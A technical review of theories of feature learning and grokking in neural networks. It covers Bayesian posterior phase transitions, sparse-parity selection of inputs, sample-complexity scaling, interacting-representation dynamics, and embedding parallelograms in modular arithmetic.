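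Without feature learning, the hidden layer keeps its prior distribution and only the output weights adapt, so the network performs regression with a fixed kernel. *Lecture notes* (2026) derives this as the limit of the posterior for small datasets, and describes two current views of what happens beyond that limit. In one, learning only multiplies the fixed kernel by a single number, while in the other it can also change the kernel's shape. Göring and colleagues recount that rescaling alone matched the test errors of fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where they don't expect such networks to learn strong features. But rescaling can't favour one input direction over another, so it can't describe a network that finds a target direction.

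### Gaussian amplification and specialisation

The simplest change of shape affects one direction. Consider a hidden neuron's summed input h(x) = w·x, where each of the d weights has variance 1/d under the prior. Across neurons, the covariance of h(x) and h(x′) is x·x′/d. The one-direction ansatz assumes that the summed inputs stay Gaussian with mean zero, but that their covariance becomes

Q(x, x′) = (x·x′ + D(β·x)(β·x′))/d.

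The added term has rank one, and D measures how much learning amplifies the feature β·x. The variance of the overlap m = w·β rises from 1/d to (1 + D)/d, while all other directions keep their variance. The resulting kernel has the same form as the one that silent alignment produces in linear networks. For deeper layers, *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) replaces x·x′/d with the covariance K(x, x′) inherited from the previous layer, and β·x with a feature Φ(x). The added term becomes DλΦ(x)Φ(x′), where λ is the strength of Φ in K.

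They compare this pattern, which they call Gaussian feature learning, with two others. In one, D = 0 and the layer learns no features. In the other, called specialisation, some individual neurons align with the feature, so that each one's summed input is close to μΦ(x) with a definite non-zero μ, while the other neurons keep their prior distribution.

Amplification and specialisation can produce the same covariance. With 400 inputs, m has variance 0.0025 under the prior. If 1 per cent of the neurons move to m = ±1, the average of m² rises about fivefold, as it would if every neuron had D = 4. A histogram of m would distinguish the two, because amplification widens the central peak and specialisation adds separate peaks.

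The difference also affects what the layer can compute. In the amplified layer, a typical overlap is only about 0.11, so an S-shaped activation function stays almost linear in β·x. A specialised neuron responds to β·x over the curved part of the function, so it can help represent a nonlinear target.

### A phase transition in one overlap

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, calculate when a network switches from amplification to specialisation. The target is

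y = z + ε(z³ − 3z),  z = β·x,

with ε = −0.3, and the student is f(x) = Σaᵢ erf(wᵢ·x) with N neurons. A network can learn the linear part easily. The cubic part is much harder for a fixed kernel, which needs a number of examples of order d³.

The reduction to a single variable takes four steps.

1. Treat the neurons as independent, given the network's average remaining error. A weight vector w then gains probability if the neuron's activation correlates with that error, and loses probability if w is long.
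2. Replace sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs.
3. Assume that the remaining error has the same two components as the target, bz + c(z³ − 3z), with unknown b and c.
4. Replace the squared length of w perpendicular to β with its average, which is accurate when d is large.

Only the overlap m = w·β is left. For the weight decay in their experiments, the result is

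−log p(m) = d[m² − (u/π) r (b − cr)²] + constant,  r = m²/(1 + m²).

The number u is the effective interaction,

u = gn²/(κ²dN),

where n is the number of examples, κ is the noise variance and g/N is the prior variance of an output weight. Doubling the data or halving the noise quadruples u, while doubling the width at fixed g halves it. The values of b and c have to be consistent with p(m), because the neurons drawn from p(m) determine the kernel, and regression with that kernel determines the remaining error.

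Near m = 0, the expression in brackets is m²(1 − ub²/π), so the variance of m is its prior value multiplied by the amplification 1 + D = 1/(1 − ub²/π). The amplification comes from the linear error b that the network has not yet removed, and it grows smoothly with u. With 3,000 examples, 150 inputs and 700 neurons, solving the equations near the transition gives b of about 0.29 and an amplification of about six.

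The cubic error makes the next change abrupt. Until the network learns the cubic part, c stays close to −0.3, so b − cr grows with the overlap. A neuron far from m = 0 can therefore reduce the error more than the linear term alone implies. At u ≈ 30.2, this gain first balances the penalty on the larger weights, and two new minima of −log p become as deep as the one at zero. Rubin and colleagues place them at roughly m = ±1, while the formula with the experimental values gives about ±0.7. These minima depend on the sign of ε. Because erf flattens for large inputs, its cubic component has the opposite sign to its linear one, as in this target. If ε were +0.3, larger overlaps would reduce the error less and the minima would not appear.

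Physicists call such a jump between separate minima a first-order transition. Condensation is an example. When water vapour is compressed, the droplets that form lower the pressure, which stops the rest from condensing at once. Similarly, neurons that specialise reduce the error that drives specialisation. If all of them switched together, too little error would remain to keep them specialised. The network therefore enters a mixed phase, in which some neurons have switched and others still fluctuate around zero, in proportions that keep the minima equally deep. The specialised minima dominate completely only at larger u.

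To test this, they trained 200 networks at each of several noise levels for 360,000 passes through the data. The cubic component began to rise at a noise variance of about 0.18, which corresponds to u = 30.2 for these networks, so the theory predicted the position of the transition without a fitted constant. It also predicted the histogram of m over all neurons, including the rare neurons near the new minima. The agreement improved as they enlarged the networks, and the remaining differences were greatest near the transition. Matching the histogram is a stronger test than matching the output, because the networks could have learned the cubic part in some other way.

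With 150 inputs, the fixed kernel would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part, whereas these experiments used 3,000. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that a number of examples proportional to d is enough, because the linear part is easy to learn and reveals the direction that the cubic part also depends on. But their equations contain only the ratio n/κ, so keeping that ratio proportional to d does not by itself show that n can be.

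### Modular addition and the missing generalisation gap

The second task is addition modulo a prime P. The input has two blocks of P entries, each with a single 1 marking one of the two numbers, and the network has one output for each possible answer. The hidden neurons square their summed inputs. The theory uses the complete addition table as training data, which gives the problem two symmetries. Shifting both numbers, or multiplying both by the same non-zero number, only rearranges the answers. Because of these symmetries, the average remaining error always equals the target times a number a, so a replaces the pair b and c.

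The symmetries also separate the weights into frequencies. Let r and s be the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's weights for the first and the second number. Leaving out an extra penalty, their distribution is

−log p(r, s) = P[½(r² + s²) − ua²r²s²] + constant,

with u = 2gP²/(κ²N). Large weights cost probability in proportion to their squares, but the gain depends on the product r²s², because a neuron helps with addition only if it responds to the same frequency in both numbers. For small weights the cost always exceeds the gain. The state without features therefore remains a local minimum, and any useful solution has to appear some distance away from it.

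The gain would grow without limit at large weights, so Rubin and colleagues add a penalty on the sixth powers of r and s, which they chose because it makes the calculation easier. They get similar results with a more natural penalty, but only under a further approximation. For P = 401 and 1,000 neurons, the mixed phase begins when the noise variance falls to about 0.227, and the specialised solutions dominate below about 0.175. The size of the remaining error falls by 30 per cent over this small range.

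They compared these results with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov instead of training new networks. In the specialised state, the weights for each number follow a cosine wave with an arbitrary phase, and Gromov had found cosine weights in trained networks. His finding supports the predicted form of the features but doesn't test the two noise thresholds, which depend on the added penalty.

In the usual examples of grokking, a network fits its training data long before it succeeds on new data. The calculation can't reproduce this delay in either task. Replacing sums over examples with averages over all inputs makes training error and test error the same, and the complete addition table leaves no new examples to test on. The theory instead predicts a sudden improvement as noise, data or width changes. Theories that explain grokking through the arrangement of learned embeddings address the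 delay more directly.

Rubin and colleagues looked for the delay in simulations of the cubic task with only 600 examples and ε = −1.2. They trained 50 networks at each of three widths for 7 million passes. At 2,800 neurons, the histogram of overlaps had a single peak. Extra peaks appeared at 1,400 neurons and grew at 700. At 700, the test loss also changed little for a long time before dropping sharply. These networks thus showed both specialisation and delayed generalisation, but the theory did not predict the length of the delay.

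### Sparse parity and the selection of inputs

In the cubic task, a linear signal helps the network find the direction. Göring and colleagues study a harder case, sparse parity. Each input is a list of 35 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the target is the product of four of them. The target is uncorrelated with any single number and with the product of any two or three of them, so the network gets no such help. They trained networks of 512 ReLU neurons on 10 to 10,000 examples, with various amounts of noise, for up to 7.5 million steps.

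Their order parameter is the average product of the network's output and the target, which is 0 when the network has learned nothing about the target and 1 when it has learned the target fully. They find its value by iterating to self-consistency, as in dynamical mean-field theory. Each step uses the actual training examples, so the calculation includes the effects of a limited sample, unlike the one for the cubic task.

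At low noise, the trained networks made no progress on the target with 100 examples but had begun to learn it with 1,000. Plain mean-field theory also has a transition from zero to non-zero values, in roughly the right place, while regression with the infinite-width kernel improves only gradually. But after the transition, the theory's test error falls much more slowly than the networks' does. Over the full range of noise and data, the predicted boundary between success and failure is blurred and somewhat displaced.

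The trained weights suggested why, since only 9 of the 512 neurons had become strongly correlated with the target. In those 9, the weights on the four relevant inputs were much larger than those on the other 31 inputs. Göring and colleagues attribute this to self-reinforcing selection of inputs. All neurons respond to the same error, but a neuron that happens to be better aligned receives a larger gradient, so its alignment grows. As it improves the output, the error shrinks for all the others, and weight decay keeps them small. Plain mean-field theory draws neurons independently, and their distribution had much weaker tails than the trained network's, so too few of them were strongly aligned.

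Drawing neurons independently can't be the whole problem, though. The mixed phase in the cubic task also comes from independent neurons, because a single distribution can have several peaks. Nor does the repair make the neurons interact directly. It gives each input coordinate j its own prior variance 1/ρⱼ, shared by all neurons, and adjusts it to the weights:

ρⱼ = (α₀ + N/2)/(α₀/d + (N/2)⟨wⱼ²⟩).

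Here ⟨wⱼ²⟩ is the average squared weight on input j. The constant α₀ hardly matters as long as it is much smaller than N. With α₀ = 4, as in the experiments, if the neurons ignore an input, ⟨wⱼ²⟩ stays at 1/35 and ρⱼ is 35, the original penalty on large weights. If ⟨wⱼ²⟩ rises to 0.5, ρⱼ falls to about 2. The weights on that input can then grow further, which lowers the penalty again. This technique, automatic relevance determination, dates from Bayesian neural networks of the 1990s.

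With this change, the theory closely matched the networks' test error across the range of data and noise. It reproduced the sharp boundary and a region where moderate noise reduced the number of examples needed. It gave similar results for a target that depends on 2 of 18 Gaussian inputs. For parity with unlimited data, Göring and colleagues prove that the noise variance at which learning begins scales as 1/√(dk) in the plain theory and 1/√k in the modified one, where d is the number of inputs and k is the number of relevant inputs. With 35 inputs, the difference is a factor of about six. The proof assumes that the weights on the relevant inputs are already slightly larger than the rest.

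The theory fits well, but its learnable variances have no counterpart in the training of the real networks, which used ordinary weight decay, the same for every input. The variances stand in for an effect that the plain approximation loses. They also favour features that align with single inputs. If a target direction were spread equally over all 35 inputs, every ρⱼ would change by the same amount, and the theory could not single out that direction, whereas the rank-one term D can. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that their repair may suit sparse tasks best, and they leave open how to treat deeper networks and distributed features.

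Selecting inputs does not require a neural network. LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, also learns features under the definition of feature learning that Shang and colleagues propose, provided it identifies the right inputs.

Solving the repaired theory took 512 simulated neurons and 7.5 million rounds of updates, so it required at least as much computation as training the networks. The repaired theory is useful mainly for showing what the plain theory lacked.

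### Comparing patterns to predict sample size

*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* avoids such calculations by estimating only how the required number of examples scales. It starts from a bound on the alignment A, the overlap between the network's output and the target, which has to be close to 1 for a good fit. Suppose that a random network drawn from the prior reaches this alignment with probability e^(−E). Training changes that probability by weighting each network according to its loss. Since the loss is never negative, and the average squared error k of random networks limits the normalising constant, the posterior probability of good alignment is less than

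exp(nk/2κ − E).

Learning therefore requires at least n = 2κE/k examples. For example, if κ = k and only one random network in e^1000 fits the target, learning requires at least 2,000 examples.

The remaining task is to estimate E, which measures how unusual a successful network is. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel assume a pattern for each layer, add up the layers' contributions to E, and choose the combination of patterns with the lowest total. The table below gives these contributions, without constants, for a two-layer network whose target is a Hermite polynomial of degree q in β·x. The last column is for q = 3 and d = N = 100.

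| Pattern | Cost in the hidden layer | Cost in the output weights | Lowest total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feature learning | 0 | d^q | d^q | 1,000,000 |
| Amplification by D | ND | (d/D)^q | (Nd)^(q/(q+1)) | 1,000 |
| M specialised neurons | Md | N/M | √(Nd) | 100 |

The hidden-layer penalties follow from the prior. The typical overlap is 1/√d, and a weight vector with an overlap of 1 has a log probability lower by about d/2. Amplification lowers the log probability much less per neuron, but it does so for all N neurons. The penalty on the output weights falls as the hidden layer represents the target more strongly. For specialisation, the total penalty is lowest with √(N/d) specialised neurons, which is about ten when there are 100 times as many neurons as inputs.

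For a linear target, amplification and specialisation have the same total cost, √(Nd). For a cubic target in a network whose width is proportional to d, specialisation has the lowest cost. A network does without feature learning only if N is much larger than d⁵. These estimates assume that the output weights have a prior variance of order 1/N. Under the mean-field scaling of the previous section, specialisation still has the lowest cost for a cubic target at widths proportional to d, but that cost rises to N√d. By this estimate, mean-field scaling preserves feature learning in very wide networks but requires more data.

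The experiments with two-layer networks agreed with the table. For a cubic target, the number of examples needed grew in proportion to d when N = d, and the number of specialised neurons grew as √(N/d). However, the experiments used an alignment threshold of only 0.1, so they tested when learning begins, while the bound concerns nearly complete learning.

With two hidden layers of widths N₁ and N₂, several patterns can give the same scaling. In one, the first layer stays random and some second-layer neurons specialise on β·x. The total that determines how much data is needed is then √(N₂d). In another, some first-layer neurons specialise on β·x and every second-layer neuron aligns weakly with the cubic target itself, which gives a total of (N₁N₂d)^(1/3). If both widths are proportional to d, so are both totals, and we can't tell from the amount of data needed which features the network learns.

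The predicted response to width does distinguish them. Widening the first layer increases the penalty only for the pattern that uses first-layer specialisation, so that pattern should eventually disappear. In networks with 10 inputs and 10 second-layer neurons, the number of specialised first-layer neurons initially grew as (N₁/d)^(1/3), as predicted. As N₁ increased further, second-layer neurons came to represent β·x instead, and the first layer returned towards its random state. Alignment curves for networks of different sizes also coincided when plotted against n/d.

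For a softmax attention layer with H heads, the target is a sum of products of three input coordinates, one from one token and two from another. With L tokens of d coordinates each, the estimated number of examples needed is Ld³ without feature learning and √(HLd³) with specialised heads. With specialised heads, a sequence four times as long should therefore need only twice as many examples. Consistent with this specific prediction, alignment in small two-head networks, with 8 or 16 coordinates per token and up to 720 tokens, depended on n/√(Ld³), where n is the number of examples.

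The method can also fail to distinguish between patterns. For a ReLU network that classifies the parity of two inputs, it gives the same estimate, √(Nd), for many specialised neurons as for very few neurons with large weights. In the experiments, a few neurons grew large, in proportion to (N/d)^(1/4). The 9 large neurons that Göring and colleagues found on four-bit parity also fit this pattern.

All these targets depend on very few directions. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) considers targets with as many features as the network has neurons, and calculates the best performance any learner could reach. With one hidden layer, features become learnable in successive steps as the dataset grows. With two hidden layers, nothing is learnable until the number of examples is of order N₁d, when the whole first layer and the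 strongest second-layer features become learnable at once. For widths proportional to d, this means about d² examples instead of d. The linear scaling in the three-layer experiments therefore depends on the target having a single direction.

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel present their rules for how features pass from layer to layer as heuristics, supported by arguments and numerical checks. They have not extended these rules to general convolutional networks or transformers, or to superposition, where a layer stores several interacting features in overlapping directions. The bound also becomes uninformative as the noise κ goes to zero, because 2κE/k goes to zero too. A network may then fit its training examples without aligning with the target, and the true number needed can be much larger.

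### What an end state leaves open about training

A first-order transition makes it especially uncertain whether a training run will match the posterior. The posterior may favour specialised neurons while the run is still near the old minimum, just as clean water can stay liquid below its freezing point. In the cubic task, the barrier between the minima at the transition is about 1.5 in −log p for 150 inputs, so noise easily carries neurons across it. With 1,500 inputs and the same u, the barrier would be about 15. Crossing it would take several hundred thousand times as long, since escape times grow roughly exponentially with barrier height. The predicted state therefore becomes harder to reach in the limit of large d, where the predicted transition is sharp.

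However, training may avoid the barrier. Before the network has learned the linear part, b is close to 1 and ub²/π is about 9.6 at the transition, so m = 0 is not yet a minimum if the output weights adapt quickly. Neurons could then move far along β and settle in a specialised minimum as b falls. Whether they do depends on the initial weights and on how fast the two layers learn, neither of which appears in the posterior.

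The same caution applies to self-reinforcing selection. Göring and colleagues describe it as a process in which some neurons get ahead of others, but their evidence consists of trained weights and final test errors. In the repaired theory, the feedback between weights and variances occurs over rounds of the solution method, and they state that this feedback does not model the steps of training. Tracking individual neurons during training would test their explanation more directly by showing whether small early differences in alignment predict which neurons later specialise.

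A network can also learn a feature during training and lose it by the end, as in Montanari and Urbani's work on overfitting. Their setting has no weight decay or added noise, and so no posterior of the kind used here, but it shows that the final state of a long run can be a poor predictor of what a network stopped early has learned.

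## Representations as interacting points

The posterior theories keep a distribution over a layer's weights. A more drastic reduction drops the weights and treats each input's hidden representation as a point that moves during training. The points influence one another because the same later layers process all of them, so a change that corrects the output for one input also changes the output for its neighbours.

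### Two inputs and three variables

Van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, split a network at a hidden layer into an encoder, which turns an input x into its representation h(x), and a decoder, which turns h(x) into the output f(x). They assume that both maps are smooth and that the network is flexible enough to change them freely. If two inputs x₁ and x₂ have nearby representations, both maps are approximately linear around the midpoint, so a matrix of slopes for each map and an average output describe the network there.

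The main assumption is that gradient descent acts directly on these slopes instead of through the weights. Two effective learning rates, 1/τ_h for the encoder and 1/τ_y for the decoder, represent all the effects of the architecture and have to be fitted to each network. The resulting equations are those of a two-layer linear network, but they describe only the neighbourhood of two points in a network that may be deep and nonlinear.

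The ansatz is that the two representations move together or apart while the line between them keeps its direction. In the linearised model, this is exact if the decoder responds only to differences along that line. When the targets differ and the weights start small, the first phase of training brings the decoder close to this state, as in silent alignment. Three variables remain:

- S = |h(x₂) − h(x₁)|², the squared distance between the representations,
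- F = |f(x₂) − f(x₁)|², the squared distance between the outputs,
- w = F − (f(x₂) − f(x₁))·(y₂ − y₁), which compares the difference in outputs with the difference in targets.

If X and Y are the squared distances between the inputs and between the targets, the equations are

dS/dt = −Xw/τ_h,
dF/dt = −w(S/τ_y + XF/(τ_h S)),
dw/dt = −(3w − F + Y)S/(2τ_y) − X(F + w)w/(2τ_h S).

When the outputs point in the right direction but are still too close together, w is negative and the representations move apart until w reaches zero.

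The first two equations imply that F/S − τ_h S/(τ_y X) never changes. At the end of training F equals Y, which leaves a quadratic equation for the final squared distance. Its solution is

S∞ = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²),
A = S₀ − (τ_y/τ_h)XF₀/S₀,  B = √(τ_y/τ_h)·√(XY),

where S₀ and F₀ are the starting values. B depends on the data and A on the initial weights. Take equal rates, inputs at distance 2 and targets at distance 1, so that X = 4, Y = 1 and B = 2. The table gives the final squared distance for three values of A, and for the same inputs with identical targets.

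| Initial-weight term A | Targets at distance 1 | Identical targets |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 (small weights) | 2 | near 0 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 10 |
| −10 | 0.4 | 0 |

When the initial weights are small (the rich regime), the targets determine whether the representations of the two inputs end up close together or far apart. With A = 10 (the lazy regime), the targets have little effect, and the representations mostly keep the distance set by the random initial weights.

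As in linear networks, large weights alone don't produce the lazy result. With equal rates, A is X times the difference between the squared slopes of the encoder and the decoder, the counterpart of the imbalance λ. But random slopes are rarely equal, and the typical difference between them grows with their size. When A is negative, the decoder starts out steep, so a small distance between the representations is enough to produce the required difference in outputs.

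### Tests on deep networks

Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with 20 fully connected layers of 500 units on two data points, and recorded S, F and w at the middle layer. After they fitted the two rates, the theory matched all three curves quite well. It also matched variants with convolutional layers, skip connections, dropout, narrower layers, only two hidden layers, or other activation functions. They chose the initial scale separately for each variant to get rich learning, so the result doesn't show that these architectures behave alike under the same settings.

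Van Rossem and Saxe tested whether two fitted constants would be enough to match any smooth curves. They altered the equations in four ways, for example by dropping a term or changing a sign, and refitted the constants each time. The squared error rose from 0.92 to between 2.99 and 16.61. They also fitted the constants at one pair of input and target distances and used them to predict the final distance between representations for other pairs. This is a harder test because the constants were not refitted for the other pairs.

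The exclusive-or task has four data points and two possible outputs. Using the rates from the two-point experiments, the formula predicts that when training starts from small weights, the two points in each class merge because their targets agree. This happened in the 20-layer network. In a two-layer network, only one of the two pairs merged. Such a network can fit the task, but its single-layer encoder can't move the four points freely, so the assumption of flexibility fails.

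The theory also fails in the earlier half of the 20-layer network. With small weights, each layer shrinks the distance between the two inputs, so the representations start close enough for the linear approximation only in later layers. In those layers, the fitted encoder rate rises with depth and the decoder rate falls, as expected if each rate grows with the number of weights in its part of the network.

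The optimiser affects how the representations move during training more than where they end up. Under Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the theory fitted the curves poorly, especially early in training, but its predictions of the final arrangement were still good.

Van Rossem and Saxe tested the predicted final arrangement with many points on a dataset of 1,800 small images of a blob. In one context the network has to report the blob's horizontal position, and in the other its vertical position. In a five-layer tanh network with small initial weights, the representations collapsed along whichever position was irrelevant. With large initial weights, both positions remained. The formula also predicts that images from different contexts merge if they have the same target. At first the two contexts formed separate lines, which merged only when van Rossem and Saxe made the initial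 weights even smaller. They attribute this to the larger distance between inputs from different contexts, which takes longer to disappear.

### From pairs to whole datasets

On MNIST, the distance between randomly chosen images of a 0 and a 1 qualitatively followed the two-point curves, even though the network was also training on all the other digits. For the final distances among 100 images, averaged over 50 networks, the correlation between theory and experiment was 0.703. It fell to 0.512 when pairs of images of the same digit were excluded.

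The lower number is more informative, because any network that classifies digits well is likely to place images of the same digit close together. If every digit has its own output, all pairs of different digits have the same target distance, so for these pairs B depends only on how different the images look. The correlation of 0.512 would then mostly reflect that dissimilar images stay further apart, which may partly be true before training.

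The formula's predictions for separate pairs can also contradict one another, for example by placing A close to B and B close to C, but A far from C. Van Rossem and Saxe reduced such conflicts by averaging each prediction with those for nearby points, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary". They say there is no clear path to extending the approach to larger datasets.

In their later paper, *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) avoid this problem by choosing a task in which merging pairs is enough. They train recurrent networks to report whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. After training on all sequences of up to ten symbols, a network could be accurate on sequences of 10,000, even though the training loss does not reward accuracy on sequences longer than ten.

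Here, a point is the network's hidden state after it has received a sequence. If two sequences lead to the same state, any continuation produces the same outputs after either one. Once enough states have merged, each new symbol leads to a state that already exists, and the network works as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. If it answers correctly on a large enough set of short sequences, it answers correctly on sequences of any length.

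Two states merge when B = 0 and A < 0. The first condition requires the same target after every continuation in the training data. For the second, the calculation adds up the influence of all N continuations, which gives roughly

C < N·G^(n−m),

where C is an unknown constant, G < 1 is the factor by which each step initially shrinks distances, m is the length of the shorter of the two sequences and n is the length of the shortest continuation. Merging therefore requires sequences that are long enough, enough data, and small enough initial weights.

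The experiments agreed with all these predictions. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged had the same correct answers for every continuation, and merging began only above a threshold length. As van Rossem and Saxe increased the data or reduced the initial weights, accuracy on sequences of length 100 jumped from chance to perfect. But many pairs that could have merged did not, perhaps because they never came close. The final automaton therefore had many more states than the two the task requires, although it computed the same function.

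The three-variable reduction does not capture the first part of this process. In the trained networks, states first spread into a tree with a separate branch for each sequence, then later merged. In the reduced model, the distance between two points with the same targets can only shrink towards its final value. To reproduce the initial separation, van Rossem and Saxe had to let the two points move at different speeds, which required nine variables. The account also applies only partly to transformers. In one trained on modular subtraction, the attention patterns merged but the hidden representations showed no clear merging.

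### Why different networks might agree

If the initial weights are small, the two-point formula depends on the architecture only through the ratio of the two rates. This could explain why networks with different architectures often learn similar representations. However, the evidence for that similarity is unsettled. Simon and colleagues cite work showing that the apparent convergence depends strongly on how similarity is measured.

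*Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on the noise of stochastic gradient descent. In a linear network, multiplying the weights entering a layer by an invertible matrix and the weights leaving it by the inverse changes the representation but not the output, so most solutions with the lowest loss don't share a representation. The noise favours those that do, and gradually erases the influence of the initial weights. In the two-point theory, which has no noise, A keeps its influence forever. Long noisy training from large, unbalanced weights could therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

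### Parallelograms in arithmetic

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, apply interacting points to grokking. Their network learns to add two numbers, which it receives as symbols with no information about their size. It assigns each number i a trainable vector Eᵢ, called an embedding, then adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder.

Suppose the training data contain two pairs with the same answer, i + j = m + n. The decoder has to give the same output for Eᵢ + Eⱼ and Eₘ + Eₙ. If it never gives the same output for different inputs, the two sums must be equal,

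Eᵢ + Eⱼ = Eₘ + Eₙ,

so the four embeddings form a parallelogram. Parallelograms let the network answer questions it has not seen. If it has learned 6 + 8 and E₅ + E₉ equals E₆ + E₈, it also gets 5 + 9 right.

A small case shows how a few examples fix all the embeddings. With the numbers 0 to 3, training on 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 gives

E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁,  E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂. The four embeddings are therefore equally spaced on a line, and a network that has also seen 2 + 2 can answer 1 + 3.

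To describe how the embeddings reach this arrangement, Liu and colleagues replace the real loss with an effective loss that leaves out the decoder,

ℓ = (1/(|P|Z)) Σ |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|²,  Z = Σₖ|Eₖ|².

The first sum runs over the set P of parallelograms that the training data imply. Dividing by Z keeps the embeddings from all shrinking to zero. Since ℓ is quadratic apart from this division, gradient flow is linear up to an overall change of scale. For one-dimensional embeddings, collected in a list R,

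dR/dt = −HR,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Each eigenvector of H decays as e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue. Two eigenvalues are always zero, because shifting or stretching equally spaced points leaves them equally spaced. The third smallest, λ₃, sets the time the slowest irregularity takes to disappear. Liu and colleagues call it the grokking rate. With a learning rate η, the delay is of order 1/(λ₃η) steps.

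In the example with four numbers, λ₃ is 2.76/Z for the two parallelograms in the training data and 4/Z for all three possible ones, so the embeddings would line up about 45 per cent faster with all three. If the training data implied only the first parallelogram, it would not determine E₃, and λ₃ would be zero.

The theory qualitatively reproduced the paths of one-dimensional embeddings in trained networks, and the measured delay shortened with more data, as predicted. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that holding the embeddings fixed during training suppresses grokking in modular addition, which supports the idea that they matter.

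### The critical amount of data

The numbers 0 to 9 form 55 different pairs. Liu and colleagues calculated that the probability that a random training set fixes all the embeddings rises sharply when the set contains about 40 per cent of these pairs. At about this fraction, the networks in their experiments also began to form nearly all the possible parallelograms within 10,000 steps.

Counting equations explains this number. Ten embeddings on a line require eight independent equations, since the shift and the scale are free. If k training pairs have the same sum, they provide k − 1 equations, so the total is the number of pairs minus the number of different sums. Forty per cent of the data is 22 pairs, which cover 13 or 14 different sums on average, giving eight or nine equations.

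The same count suggests that 40 per cent is not a general constant. For the numbers 0 to 99, about 220 of the 5,050 pairs, or 4 per cent, provide the 98 equations needed. The true threshold would be somewhat higher, because some equations repeat others and some numbers don't appear, but it would still be far below 40 per cent.

Liu and colleagues note that their threshold agrees with earlier experiments on transformers, which used much larger tables. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), transformers learning addition modulo 113 grokked with 30 to 50 per cent of the table and generalised immediately with 60 per cent or more. With 10 or 20 per cent, they did not generalise within 40,000 passes through the data. Counting equations would give a much lower threshold for such a large table, so something else must limit these networks, and the agreement is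 probably a coincidence.

Lazy training is one possible explanation. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) argues that a network needs a constant fraction of the table only while it remains in the lazy regime. Its transformers, trained on 2p^(5/3) examples of addition modulo p, grokked after a delayed move to the rich regime. That number of examples is 41 per cent of the table for p = 113, but would be only 20 per cent for p = 1,000. The critical amount of data also depends on the operation, and *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) proposes using it to measure the complexity of a modular function.

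### When the decoder learns too fast

Parallelograms form only if the decoder doesn't memorise the answers first. A flexible decoder can assign the right output to each sum separately, even if the embeddings are random. Liu and colleagues varied the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder. With a fast decoder and slow embeddings, the model memorised the training data and never generalised. It did best when the embeddings learned somewhat faster than the decoder. Grokking occurred in a band of settings between those that led to quick generalisation and those that led to memorisation.

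In a transformer learning addition modulo 53, a high rate of dropout, which randomly switches off units in the decoder during training, also removed the delay, bringing generalisation forward to under 1,000 steps. Grokking is thus partly a result of poorly chosen training settings. Conversely, using only 1,000 training images and unusually large initial weights produced grokking on MNIST.

Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, describe this competition with two points that should merge. Let c be half the distance between the points, and let a be the slope of the decoder along the line between them. With learning rates η_E for the embeddings and η_D for the decoder,

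da/dt = −2η_D c²a,  dc/dt = −η_E a²c.

The loss vanishes if either a or c reaches zero. If a reaches zero, the decoder becomes flat and the points stay apart, which Baek and colleagues identify with memorisation. If c reaches zero, the points merge, which they identify with generalisation. The quantity a²/(2η_D) − c²/η_E is constant, and the points merge if it is positive. With both rates and the initial slope equal to 1, points merge if they start at c = 0.5 but stop at c = 0.71 if they start at c = 1. This is the two-point theory for identical targets, in which the points merge if A is negative.

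The experiments in *GenEFT* are hard to reconcile with its formula. In the formula, whether the points merge depends on the ratio η_E/η_D, so the boundary between memorisation and generalisation should rise with slope +1 on a plot with logarithmic axes. *GenEFT* instead predicts and reports a slope of −1, and gives a rule of thumb that the product of the two rates must stay below about 10⁻⁷. A limit on the product is a different claim, because it would allow either the embeddings or the decoder to learn fast if the other were slow enough. Liu and colleagues found memorisation with a fast decoder and slow embeddings, which fits the ratio better.

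### What moves the embeddings after memorisation

The effective loss of Liu and colleagues is an assumption. They motivate it with a decoder that never gives the same output for different inputs. But a decoder that has memorised the data can violate this condition, and then the training loss no longer moves the embeddings. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) instead derives the embeddings' motion after memorisation from weight decay.

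The simplest example has two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and one training example, 1 + 1 = 2. Every solution with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits it, but only w₁ = w₂ = 1 adds other numbers correctly. From w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, training first moves the weights to about (0, 2), which fits the example, and then weight decay moves them to about (1, 1), the smallest weights that fit. With a weight decay of 0.01, the training error shrinks tenfold in about 0.6 units of time, while the difference between the weights takes about 115. The model learns to add other numbers long after it fits the example because weight decay is weak compared with the loss.

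Musat proves that, for the squared loss and vanishing weight decay, training after memorisation follows the steepest decrease in weight size that keeps the training loss at zero. If the second layer of a two-layer network adapts quickly, the first layer W₁ then reduces

|W₁|² + Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y),

where H now holds the hidden activations, with one row per training example, and Y holds the targets. The second term is the squared size of the smallest output weights that fit the data. It depends on the hidden layer only through HHᵀ, the similarities between examples, so it is an interaction between representations that follows from the training rule.

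Suppose two examples have representations of length 1 and similarity ρ. If they have the same answer, the term is 2/(1 + ρ), which falls from 2 to 1 as ρ rises from 0 to 1. If they have different answers, it is 2/(1 − ρ²), which rises from 2 at ρ = 0 to 10.5 at ρ = 0.9. Examples with the same answer therefore attract each other, and those with different answers repel each other when they are close.

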